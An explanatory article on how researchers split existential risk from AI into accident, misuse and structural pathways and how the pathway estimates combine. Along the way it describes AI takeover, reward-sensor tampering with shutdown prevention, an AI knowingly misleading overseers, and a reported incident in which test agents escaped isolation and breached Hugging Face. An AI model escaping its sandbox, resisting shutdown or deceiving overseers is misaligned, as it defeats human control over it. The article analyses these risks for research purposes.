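# Estimating existential risk from AI by pathway: accident, misuse and structural risk, and how the estimates combine

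## The three categories, and what a number attached to one of them means

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI leads to human extinction or to a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers disagree widely about its size, and many state their view as a probability. Some give a single figure for the total risk, informally called p(doom), often without specifying the outcome or period. Others divide the risk by pathway, the type of route by which AI leads to catastrophe, and give a figure for each.

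A common division of existential risk from AI has three categories. Accident risk comes from AI systems that behave in ways their makers and users did not intend, and it includes takeover by AI whose goals conflict with human ones. Misuse risk comes from people who deliberately use AI to cause harm or seize power. Structural risk comes from the way AI changes incentives, competition and institutions, rather than mainly from any one actor's malice or any one system's fault.

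### From two categories to three

The split into accidents and misuse came first. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early overview by Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), describes two kinds of danger. People might use AI as a weapon or a tool of social control, or someone might build an extremely powerful agent whose values conflict with humanity's interests. Holden Karnofsky expanded on this in a 2016 essay of the same title, which explained why the foundation would make AI a priority.

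In his misuse case, AI speeds up the development of another, enormously powerful technology, and authoritarians or terrorists get hold of it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a version that could end in extinction. It cites an estimate that some 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create a new pathogen. An AI assistant that supplies the missing expertise could raise that number by orders of magnitude, and only one of those people would have to want to kill as many people as possible. If AI also helps to make the pathogen deadlier and more contagious than natural ones, the infection may spread worldwide before anyone has a defence ready.

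Karnofsky traces accidents to the way programmers give a system its goals. A reinforcement learning system learns to maximise a numerical reward, such as the score in an Atari game. A far more capable system with access to the outside world might find that it can get the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and preventing anyone from shutting it down or repairing it. Formally, this is a correct solution to the problem the programmers set. Testing may never reveal this strategy, because the system needs considerable skill and real-world access to carry it out. The most extreme accident is AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human values control the world, whether or not any humans survive.

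Karnofsky also had a third category, "other risks", for harms that come from the widespread use of AI rather than from any particular accident or misuse. His example was automation that worsens inequality and people's job prospects. He expected such harms to build up gradually and to be less extreme than the other two kinds, and he tentatively gave them less attention.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, made something like that leftover its own category, with nuclear war as their main example. They objected that the two-way split directs attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. They compare AI with the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions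 about mobilisation. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to bring on the war and to widen it.

The nuclear scenario works the same way. Deterrence depends on each state's confidence that it could retaliate after a first strike. Suppose AI improves data collection and processing so much that one state can track its rival's submarines and mobile missiles. Even a purely defensive rival then has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it loses the means to respond. AI systems need not take part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. Such a war would be an existential catastrophe only if it killed everyone or if civilisation never recovered.

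Zwetsloot and Dafoe also offer a test for telling the perspectives apart. On the misuse view, harm becomes much less likely if one malicious person's motives or access change, and on the accident view, if one engineer becomes more careful. On the structural view, the risk stays about the same after any such change, much as removing one skier does little about a slope that is ready to avalanche. Structural conditions also influence AI. For example, they quote the American defence official Bob Work, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an operational advantage from the weapons' speed.

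### Other divisions now in use

Several later schemes use categories similar to these three under other names. Hendrycks and colleagues divide the risks by cause into malicious use (intentional), AI race (structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind list misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches skilled people at most mental work.) In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

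| Category | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse | Malicious use |
| Accident | Organizational risks; rogue AIs | Mistakes; misalignment | Malfunctions (reliability challenges; loss of control) |
| Structural | AI race | Structural risks | Systemic risks |

The categories match only roughly. Misuse matches best, but Shah and colleagues count as misuse only what a user does against the developer's intent. Read literally, that excludes a company or government that builds a powerful system and uses it to seize power. Misalignment does not cover this case either, because the system is doing what its developer wants. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the irreversible concentration of power as malicious use, and the broader definition of misuse risk also includes it.

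All three schemes divide accidents at about the same place, separating ordinary failures from AI that works against the people in charge of it. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by whether there is an adversary. A system that overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance has made a mistake, and testing and staged deployment are fairly effective against mistakes. Other defences are needed against a system that knowingly gives its overseers wrong answers. Hendrycks and colleagues' organizational risks fit the accident row less neatly, because they include a weak safety culture and the theft of AI systems.

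The structural category is the most loosely defined. Shah and colleagues, who include Dafoe, keep the 2019 test almost intact. They call a harm structural if nobody could have prevented it simply by changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly mean military and commercial competition, along with the evolutionary pressures that might shape AI systems in the long run. Bengio and colleagues count effects on the labour market and on human autonomy as systemic risks, and treat competition between developers chiefly as a pressure on safety. They also note that the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic" differently, for general-purpose models that pose risks of large-scale harm. A probability for "systemic risk" and a probability for "AI race" may therefore cover largely different risks.

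Some classifications do not use these three categories. *The AI risk repository* (2024) is a database of risks from earlier documents, and its causal taxonomy sorts them by entity, intent and timing; 1,480 of the 1,725 entries could be coded this way. A structural risk has no obvious place under entity or intent, because no single entity causes it and nobody need intend it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys other schemes, including one that separates decisive risks, which arrive in one overwhelming event, from accumulative risks, which build up from smaller harms.

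Both Shah et al. and Bengio et al. warn that their categories overlap and leave gaps. Overlaps and gaps are tolerable when the categories are used to choose remedies, as Shah et al. intended. For example, a plan against a misaligned system that recruits a human criminal can include defences against both misalignment and misuse. They become a problem when someone assigns a probability to each category and adds the probabilities together.

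### Existential catastrophe, extinction and disaster

Extinction is the clearest case of an existential catastrophe, but the term also covers some outcomes that humanity survives. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives examples that may be similarly bad. A nuclear war or pandemic might reduce humanity to a small population that lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, leaving most future people in misery.

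Extinction is also too broad a category in one respect. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe has to be *premature* extinction. Even that might not be a catastrophe, from an impartial point of view, if other intelligent and sentient beings took humanity's place and lived well. Greaves extends this to AI, even AI that isn't sentient, provided that it goes on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. Many people will object to that, so two forecasters can picture the same future, in which AI has replaced humanity, and disagree about whether to count it as a catastrophe.

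A disaster can also be enormous without being an existential catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues put the deaths from the Black Death at 200 million, near the top of the range that historians give, and equate this to four billion deaths today, yet humanity recovered. An AI-assisted pandemic on that scale would count as an existential catastrophe only if the survivors could never rebuild.

Under one definition that Greaves considers, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a "large fraction" of the value that humanity's future would otherwise have had. This covers both extinction and permanent collapse, but nobody living through the event could be certain that it qualified. A world dictatorship might seem permanent for fifty years and then fall, in which case it was never an existential catastrophe in this sense. Greaves therefore also examines definitions based on the loss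 of *expected* value, which depend on what one could reasonably expect at the time.

### Probabilities and expected losses

Estimates of existential risk from AI are subjective probabilities, because no one can calculate them by counting how often such a catastrophe has happened. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something will happen, given what they know. Someone who assigns 0.1 to an AI takeover this century is about as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten at random. A colleague who has different information, or who weighs the same evidence differently, may assign 0.001, and it is possible that neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

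The number doesn't show how firmly the person holds it. Karnofsky tried to convey this in his forecast for transformative AI, his term for AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the probability that it would arrive within 20 years at no less than 10% "with moderate robustness", and no less than 1% "with high robustness". Most published estimates don't include a second figure of this kind.

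An expected loss is a different quantity. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by the share of the future's value that the outcome would destroy, and adds up the results. With invented figures for two outcomes:

extinction: 0.02 × 1.0 = 0.020; permanent dictatorship: 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.018; total expected loss: 0.038.

The dictatorship is more likely than extinction, but extinction contributes more to the expected loss. Two people with the same beliefs could therefore recommend different priorities if one ranks pathways by probability and the other by expected loss.

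Stating the probability of an existential catastrophe requires deciding how large a "large fraction" is, and a future that loses 40% of its value may or may not count. Calculating an expected loss requires no such cut-off, but it does require the 0.6, which is a moral judgment as much as a forecast. Greaves points out that some ethical views, such as those that give very strong priority to reducing suffering, do not treat premature extinction as an enormous loss. People who hold these views would need a different benchmark.

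### What an estimate has to state

Suppose someone says the risk from AI misuse is 5%. A listener can't interpret the figure without knowing four things besides what the speaker means by misuse.

What an estimate means depends partly on the outcome it covers. Extinction, existential catastrophe and AI takeover are different events with different probabilities, and much of the literature is about something milder than any of them. Shah and colleagues judge mistakes significantly less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause "severe harm", by which they mean incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. Such incidents can fall short of existential catastrophe, so the ranking may not hold for existential risk.

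The estimate also needs a time period. Without one, the probability of human extinction is 1, since our species will eventually die out. Someone can give 1% for the years to 2030 and 10% for the years to 2100 without contradiction, so two people's figures can be compared only if they cover the same period. For slow catastrophes, it helps to specify which event has to happen by the end date. If AI systems seize control in 2095 and the last humans die in 2110, a forecast of AI takeover by 2100 is correct, but a forecast of extinction by that date is wrong.

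An estimate may also be conditional on someone building advanced AI. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AGI arrives this century, and a 10% chance of catastrophe this century if it does, AGI contributes 6 percentage points to the unconditional risk. The forecaster also needs to define the AI being assumed. Shah and colleagues plan for a system that at least equals the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Such a system could exist for some years before it changed the economy enough to be transformative in Karnofsky's sense.

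Conditioning an estimate on AGI matters most for structural risk, because structural pathways, such as better tracking of submarines, may not need AGI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) is about how narrow systems can add to the danger indirectly. A risk factor is a condition that makes catastrophe by other routes more likely without being a route itself. An estimate that starts from "if AGI is developed" leaves out whatever narrow systems contribute if AGI is never developed.

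The remaining assumption is about how much people do to prevent the catastrophe. A forecaster may assume that they make no further effort, that they continue at the present level, or that they do more as the danger becomes clearer. Karnofsky's impression in 2016 was that the overall likelihood of a globally catastrophic accident was not high, and he said explicitly that this took into account the preventive measures he expected people to take. His judgment is therefore not a reason to skip those measures. A forecaster who assumed there would be no such measures might well have given a much higher figure while agreeing with him about everything else.

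## Whether a catastrophe can be assigned to one category

The probabilities of accident, misuse and structural catastrophe add up to the total risk only if every possible catastrophe belongs to exactly one of the three categories. The sum counts a catastrophe twice if it belongs to two categories and omits it if it belongs to none. Whether the categories meet this condition depends on their definitions, which can be tested against particular scenarios but not by experiment.

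### Foreseeable negligence

The machine learning researcher David Krueger thinks the split between accident and misuse misdescribes the most likely kind of catastrophe. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023; "x-risk" is short for existential risk), he expects developers to deploy AI recklessly and ignore the costs to everyone else, which he considers the default for any such technology without regulation. He argues that calling the result an accident makes an obvious danger sound unpredictable and excuses those who ignored it. Calling it misuse suggests that someone set out to destroy the world, but he thinks almost nobody wants that and most people are just selfish enough to accept some existential risk in return for a large personal benefit.

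Rohin Shah, lead author on the Google DeepMind safety paper, replied under Krueger's post that calling something an "accident" doesn't excuse anyone when a product is involved. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing. Shah thinks "structural" does sound like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Safety engineers use "accident" as he does. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) quotes Nancy Leveson's definition of an accident as an undesired and unplanned, "but not necessarily unexpected", event that causes a specified level of loss. Car crashes fit this definition because everyone knows they will happen, though no one wants them.

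Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but still worried that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

Much of this dispute is about connotations. If an accident is any harm that the people in charge did not intend, it covers negligence and the gap closes. But Krueger also asked whether people intend only the outcomes they seek, or also the ones they can foresee. A comment under a related post borrows a finer scale from law: intent, a known side effect, a known chance of a side effect (recklessness), a chance that the person should have known about (negligence), and a true accident that nobody could have expected. Someone who releases a system they believe has a 5% chance of taking over is reckless on this scale. Forecasters need to agree where on the scale accidents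 begin, or they will put the resulting catastrophe in different categories.

A classification can avoid this problem. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts society-wide harms from AI with a series of yes-or-no questions. The first is whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the harm comes under "diffusion of responsibility". If so, the remaining questions are whether the group expected a major impact, whether it anticipated harm and whether it intended harm. Harm that the creators foresaw but did not intend comes under "willful indifference", which would cover most of Krueger's reckless developers. Because every question has two answers, each harm falls into exactly one of six types.

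However, the category a harm falls into depends partly on the order of the questions. If nobody is primarily accountable for the technology, the first question puts the harm under diffusion of responsibility, even if some of the people involved acted out of malice. Critch and Russell also point out that a set of categories can be complete but useless, such as one that sorts harms by whether they fall on a prime-numbered day of the month.

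### Structural causes of accidents and misuse

Harm is either intended or unintended, so classifying it by intent leaves no room for a third category. Structural risk can be added only because it concerns why people acted as they did, not whether they intended the harm. The same catastrophe can therefore be unintended and have a structural cause.

Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, accept this overlap. They treat structure mainly as a perspective that an analyst can take on any risk, by looking for incentives that lead even competent and well-meaning people to do harm. They argue that, on this reading, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural. An analyst can instead ask how important structural causes are to a particular risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it.

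Clarke and Whittlestone see the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 as an accident that also had a structural cause. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried that it would make the car look overcautious beside competitors' vehicles. Misuse can also have a structural cause. In another of their examples, researchers release language models because publication brings them prestige, and other people use the models to spread misinformation.

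Clarke and Whittlestone describe slow takeovers, in which companies and armies hand more and more control to AI because they would otherwise fall behind. They regard these cases as structural only, because nobody need be malicious or incompetent. Critch and Russell tell a detailed story of this type. Firms automate their management, then nearly all their other work, and competitors that keep human workers cannot match their prices. The automated firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing come to supply one another and no longer need people as workers or customers. They pursue profit and market share by standards learned from human executives. By the time people realise that these goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms for their basic needs and cannot stop them.

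Yet this is also an AI takeover, and many forecasters count every takeover as accident risk. One of them could include it in an estimate of accident risk while another forecaster includes it in an estimate of structural risk. Adding the two estimates would then count it twice.

Clarke has since become more sceptical of the categories. In a later reply to criticism of the post, he wrote that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of all three. One could call a risk an accident if it comes mostly from incompetence, misuse if it comes mostly from malice and structural if it comes mostly from incentives, but he found it unclear what "mostly" would mean.

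*The AI risk repository* shows a similar pattern in the wider literature. Earlier documents consistently attribute malicious use to humans who act intentionally. They disagree about whether humans or AI systems cause loss of human agency, overreliance on AI and failures of governance, and about whether the cause is intentional. This may mean that authors are inconsistent, or that these risks have several causes.

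### AI as a risk factor, and harms that accumulate

Sometimes it is unclear whether a catastrophe should count as an AI catastrophe. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how existing AI systems could worsen dangers that people usually list separately. Recommendation algorithms that spread misinformation can weaken public trust in quarantines and vaccines, making a pandemic more damaging. Competition over AI can raise tension between nuclear powers and divert money and attention from other threats. It can also tempt developers of a future AGI to cut corners on safety, in which case today's AI is a risk factor for an AI takeover.

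Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of an existential nuclear war this century is 1.0% in a world without AI and 1.4% in the actual one, so AI adds 0.4 percentage points. We can't assign those 0.4 points to a separate group of wars, because any given war might have happened without AI. A forecaster who also reports AI's share should describe it as the difference between the two scenarios and not add it to the estimate of nuclear risk, which already includes it.

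Leaving out indirect effects is also a problem. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) criticises a developer's policy for covering only harm "directly caused" by a model, which misses cases where AI is one important cause among several. It adds that a family of models might together pose a catastrophic risk even if each one is below the policy's threshold.

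Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a pathway made up entirely of such contributions. In her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions from different AI systems weaken society over years, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with a decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe by seizing computing power, using it to gain more, and spreading through connected infrastructure faster than anyone can respond.

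Her example is set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments constantly monitor their citizens. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents, a blackout that a society without these problems might have survived. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

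This catastrophe doesn't fit a single category. The cyberattack is misuse, errors in AI systems make the crisis worse, and the job losses are largely structural. The distinction between decisive and accumulative risk concerns how a catastrophe develops, so it cuts across the three categories and cannot replace them. It also has unclear cases, such as Critch and Russell's automated economy, which builds up gradually but ends with AI in control.

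Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent. She concedes that the accumulative model is complex, and calls for simulations and better monitoring to develop it. For now, the model describes a possible route but gives forecasters little help in estimating its probability.

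### One scenario under four rules

A forecaster who wants separate figures for each category needs a rule for mixed cases. For example, two firms might race to build the most capable AI, one of them might deploy a system without testing it properly, and the system might take over the world. If the forecaster gives this scenario a 4% probability this century, they could divide up the 4 percentage points in at least four ways.

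The forecaster can classify a catastrophe by its **nearest cause**, the last important step before it happens. Here that step is the system's own behaviour, which nobody intended, so all 4 points go to accident risk. The writer Rob Bensinger proposed a rule with similar results in the discussion of Krueger's post. If someone tries to become dictator but fails to align the AI, he would call it an accident, because the person's aims make no difference once they have lost control. But the nearest cause can depend on the details. If the system pays a criminal to release a pathogen, the last step is a deliberate human act.

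Under the **necessary cause** rule, the forecaster counts every cause without which the catastrophe would not have happened. Suppose a well-aligned system would not have taken over, and without the race the firm would have found the fault in testing. The fault and the race were then both necessary, so the forecaster counts the full 4 points under accident and again under structural risk. But if the rival firm would soon have released an equally dangerous system, better testing at the first firm would only have delayed the disaster. The harm is then structural under the test that Shah and colleagues use, because changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

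A forecaster can classify a catastrophe by its main driver, the most important cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes this approach, sorting risks by who or what bears "primary responsibility", but it acknowledges that misuse can lead to misalignment and that systemic pressures can amplify individual failures. In the race scenario, a forecaster who thinks alignment is extremely hard will probably blame the AI system, while one who thinks it is feasible with another year of work will probably blame the race.

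Under **shared credit**, the forecaster divides the probability among the causes. The takeover needed both the fault and the race, so an equal split is a natural choice, though not the only one.

| Rule | Accident | Misuse | Structural | Sum of the entries | Probability of this takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest cause | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4% |
| Necessary cause | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4% |
| Main driver, if alignment is very hard | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4% |
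| Main driver, if alignment mainly needs time | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4% |
| Shared credit, split equally | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4% |

The entries are in percentage points. Every row assumes the same view of the future, apart from the opinion about alignment that decides the main driver, yet structural risk can account for anything from none of the total to all of it. Krueger believes that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. A colleague who attributes most of it to accidents may expect the same events but classify them by a different rule.

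Three of the rules give figures that add up correctly if the forecaster applies the same one throughout. Even then, the figures don't show how much risk a remedy would remove. An equal split assigns 2 points to structural risk, but under the assumptions above, either ending the race or correcting the fault would prevent the takeover and remove all 4. A funder who took 2 points as the most that work on competition could remove would undervalue that work by half.

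### Two real intrusions

Two recent cyber incidents show what the rules require in practice, though neither came close to an existential catastrophe. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Avcioglu (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

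OpenAI's technical report on the incident described these actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. This was an accident by nearest cause, and probably by main driver. Its necessary causes also include OpenAI's deliberate decision to disable some safeguards to measure what the models could really do, and the security flaws that the agents exploited at both companies. There had also been warnings. In May, agents had used an internal software system to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July they had compromised it and caused an outage. Krueger could reasonably call this negligence, while in Shah's usage it would still be an accident for which people could blame OpenAI.

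The incident can also be read as a case of structural risk. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, who complained that AI is developing very fast with "no real regulations to keep us safe". That is a political judgment about the background to the incident, and he did not show that a particular rule would have prevented it.

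The other incident is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. People directed the company's AI model, Claude, to break into other organisations' systems, and the model did much of the work itself. If incidents are classified by their main driver, this one is misuse, because the operators intended the intrusions. But they had to get past the model's safeguards, so the campaign also required a technical failure. An analyst could look further back and add rivalry between states as a structural cause.

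The two incidents are technically similar, because in both of them AI agents broke into computers with little human help. Whether each was an accident or misuse depends on what people wanted, which the victim of an attack may not know. Hugging Face first announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the breach from start to finish. Until OpenAI disclosed its part some days later, the public description was equally consistent with a human attacker behind the agents. Investigators can eventually find out what people wanted in a past event, but a forecaster has to assume it for an event that hasn't happened.

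### Choosing remedies

Overlap between the categories matters much less when people use them to choose remedies. A commenter on Krueger's post, zeshen, compared AI with guns, where safety procedures help prevent fatal mix-ups with prop guns, laws and security help prevent school shootings, and better international relations help prevent war. Krueger objected that AI is very unlike guns, but allowed that the distinction might help in very limited contexts only.

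The responses to the Hugging Face intrusion roughly follow the categories. Avcioglu reported that OpenAI announced tighter network restrictions, more isolated test environments and better monitoring, which are remedies for an accident. Casar called for mandatory independent testing, mandatory disclosure of incidents and international cooperation, which would change the conditions under which every developer works. Both responses can proceed without anyone deciding what fraction of the incident was structural.

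However, the remedies can interfere with one another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. These techniques make an AI less likely to pursue its own goals, but an AI that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do harm. They think alignment need not have this effect in principle, and recommend combining it with robustness, controls that limit what an AI can do, and, especially, good governance. A forecaster who lowers the estimate for accidents because alignment has improved may therefore need to raise the estimate for misuse.

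## The arithmetic of combining pathway estimates

Suppose a forecaster settles on one rule for mixed cases and gives three probabilities of existential catastrophe this century: 10% from accidents, 4% from misuse and 6% from structural causes. These figures are invented, as are the other inputs below unless a source is named. The total risk is the probability that at least one of the three pathways leads to catastrophe, which depends on both the three figures and how much the pathways overlap.

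### Exclusive, overlapping and independent pathways

Imagine 1,000 equally likely versions of the century. Accidents cause a catastrophe in 100 of them, misuse in 40 and structural conditions in 60. If the pathways are mutually exclusive, no version contains two of these catastrophes, so 100 + 40 + 60 = 200 versions contain a catastrophe and the total risk is 20%.

At the other extreme, every misuse or structural catastrophe happens in a version that also has an accident catastrophe. Then only 100 versions end badly, so the total risk is 10%.

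If the pathways are independent, it is easier to count the versions with no catastrophe. Of the 1,000 versions, 900 have no accident. Of those, 96% (864) also have no misuse catastrophe, and 94% of the 864 (about 812) have no structural catastrophe either. The total risk is 1 − 0.90 × 0.96 × 0.94 = 18.8%. This is slightly below the simple sum of 20%, which counts the roughly 12 versions with multiple catastrophes more than once.

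With *a*, *m* and *s* for the three probabilities, the rules are:

- mutually exclusive: total = *a* + *m* + *s*
- independent: total = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*)(1 − *s*)
- full overlap: total = the largest of *a*, *m* and *s*

The first and third rules also give the lower and upper limits on the total. However the pathways are related, the total can't be lower than the largest estimate or higher than the sum of the estimates (or 100%, if the sum exceeds that).

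A forecaster who can state conditional probabilities doesn't need to assume anything about how the pathways overlap. The formula is the same as for independent pathways, except that *m* is now the probability of a misuse catastrophe given no accident catastrophe, and *s* is the probability of a structural catastrophe given neither of the others. In the mutually exclusive case, for example, misuse causes a catastrophe in 40 of the 900 versions without an accident, or 4.4%, and structural causes do so in 60 of the remaining 860, or 7.0%. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.956 × 0.930 = 0.80, so the total risk is again 20%.

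How to combine the estimates depends partly on how the forecaster classified catastrophes with several causes. If the forecaster assigned each catastrophe only to its nearest cause or main driver, the estimates are mutually exclusive and can be added. If the forecaster counted it under every necessary cause, the estimates overlap. Adding them would then count some catastrophes more than once, and the independence formula would also be wrong because it assumes that overlaps happen only by coincidence.

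Toby Ord addresses the same problem for existential risks of all kinds in *The Precipice* (2020). He expects some positive correlation between most pairs of risks, meaning that a world that suffers one is more likely than average to suffer the other. He suggests assuming independence first, then checking how the answer changes if the risks are fully correlated or fully anticorrelated. For the figures above, the total is 18.8% under independence, 10% under full correlation and 20% under full anticorrelation. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four readers as an exercise in finding faults with Ord's chapter, accepts his mathematics as very solid and directs its objections elsewhere.

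When the estimates are small, adding the risks gives nearly the same total as multiplying the chances of avoiding each one. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's caveat that his estimates are meant only to show the right order of magnitude, and estimates that rough can't distinguish 18.8% from 20%. The choice of method matters much more when the estimates are large. For a pessimist who puts accidents at 50%, misuse at 30% and structural risk at 40%, the sum is 120%, which is impossible. If the pathways are independent, the total is 1 − 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 79%.

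| Relationship between the pathways | 10%, 4% and 6% | 50%, 30% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Full overlap | 10% | 50% |
| Independent | 18.8% | 79% |
| Mutually exclusive | 20% | Impossible (sum of 120%) |

A sum above 100% means that the three figures overlap somewhere, so the forecaster can't also claim that they describe separate events, though each figure could still be right. A sum of 95% is possible without overlap, but it deserves the same suspicion.

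### Counting a race twice

The most likely source of overlap is a risk factor. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* repeats Ord's usual example, a war between great powers, which could push governments to use or develop weapons capable of causing an existential catastrophe. A race between AI developers could work the same way, by giving them less time to test their systems and less reason to restrict access.

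Suppose there is a 50% chance of such a race. If it happens, the probability of an accident catastrophe is 15% and that of a misuse catastrophe is 6%. If it does not, the probabilities are 5% and 2%. Within each case, the two pathways are independent.

| | Accident | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds with a race | 15% | 6% | 1 − 0.85 × 0.94 = 20.1% |
| Worlds without a race | 5% | 2% | 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9% |
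| Average | 10% | 4% | 13.5% |

A forecaster who doesn't know whether there will be a race should give a total of 13.5%. Without a race, the total would be 6.9%, so the possibility of a race accounts for the other 6.6 percentage points. Those points are already in the table as extra accident and misuse risk. Entering them again as "structural risk" would raise the total to 20.1%, which in this example happens to equal the risk in a world where a race is certain.

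The mistake is hard to detect from published figures. The averages in the last row are 10% for accidents and 4% for misuse, the same as in the first example, and 6.6 points is close to that example's 6% for structural risk. A reader who sees only 10%, 4% and 6% can't tell whether they describe three separate pathways, with a total near 19% or 20%, or two pathways and a race, with a total near 14%.

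*The AI Risk Spectrum* avoids the problem in its classification, though it doesn't calculate a total. It lists race dynamics, corporate indifference and failures of coordination as "risk amplifiers", separate from its main categories, because they make every category more likely and more severe. It still has a systemic category for harms such as the concentration of power or the gradual loss of human skills. A forecaster can likewise enter a structural probability only for catastrophes that need neither an accident nor misuse. If such a pathway, perhaps the automated economy that Critch and Russell describe, has an independent 2% chance of causing catastrophe in both kinds of world, the total in the race example rises from 13.5% to 15.2%.

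Preventing the race would remove the full 6.6 points of risk only if another assumption also holds, that the race itself raises the other risks. Developers might race in exactly the worlds where AI turns out to be unusually powerful, and powerful AI is dangerous with or without a race. Preventing the race would then remove fewer than 6.6 points, even though every figure in the table is correct.

Ord's practice shows the opposite danger. He has said that his estimates for risks such as nuclear war did not include their role as risk factors, for example how living on the brink of a war that never comes affects other dangers. This prevents double counting, because any effect of nuclear tension on AI risk belongs in the figure for AI. But someone who reads the nuclear estimate as the whole benefit of avoiding nuclear tension will underestimate that benefit. Factors can also lower risk. *Current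 and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* acknowledges that AI could help deal with other existential threats, and does not settle whether the net effect is to raise or lower risk. A forecaster who compares the total risk in worlds with and without AI would have to subtract any such benefit.

A shared factor also makes the pathways correlated. In the race example the effect is tiny. Treating accidents and misuse as independent, with overall probabilities of 10% and 4%, would give a total of 13.6% instead of 13.5%. The effect grows as the probabilities rise. Suppose a race has a 50% chance of happening, and would raise the probability of an accident catastrophe from 20% to 80% and of a misuse catastrophe from 10% to 50%. The averages are 50% and 30%, which would give a total of 65% if the pathways were independent, but the true total is 59%. It is lower because the two catastrophes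 are more likely to occur together, which leaves a higher chance that neither occurs.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace several routes to catastrophe, including misaligned AI, harmful use, organisational failure and competition. They argue that the interactions between these routes don't justify one universal risk equation, so they give no probability. They advise looking for alternative routes and shared weaknesses before claiming that a safeguard on one pathway has lowered the overall risk. That is sensible, but anyone who states a total has already assumed something about how the pathways interact, and a formula at least makes that assumption explicit.

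### Which catastrophe comes first

Once humanity is extinct, it cannot suffer a second existential catastrophe. The independence formula therefore treats each input as the probability that a pathway would cause a catastrophe if no other pathway caused one first. Statisticians who study causes of death call this problem competing risks, since someone who dies of a heart attack at 60 can't die of cancer at 70.

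One solution is to ask which catastrophe comes first. Every version of the century that contains a catastrophe has exactly one first catastrophe, ignoring ties. These probabilities are therefore mutually exclusive and add up to the total. To calculate them from the original inputs, the forecaster has to say something about timing. If the pathways are independent and the yearly danger from each stays constant, then:

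probability that an accident comes first = total × ln(1 − *a*) ÷ ln(1 − total)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With the pessimist's figures, this gives 0.79 × 0.693 ÷ 1.561, or about 35%. An accident would cause a catastrophe in half of all versions if nothing else could, but in some of those versions misuse or structural conditions cause one first.

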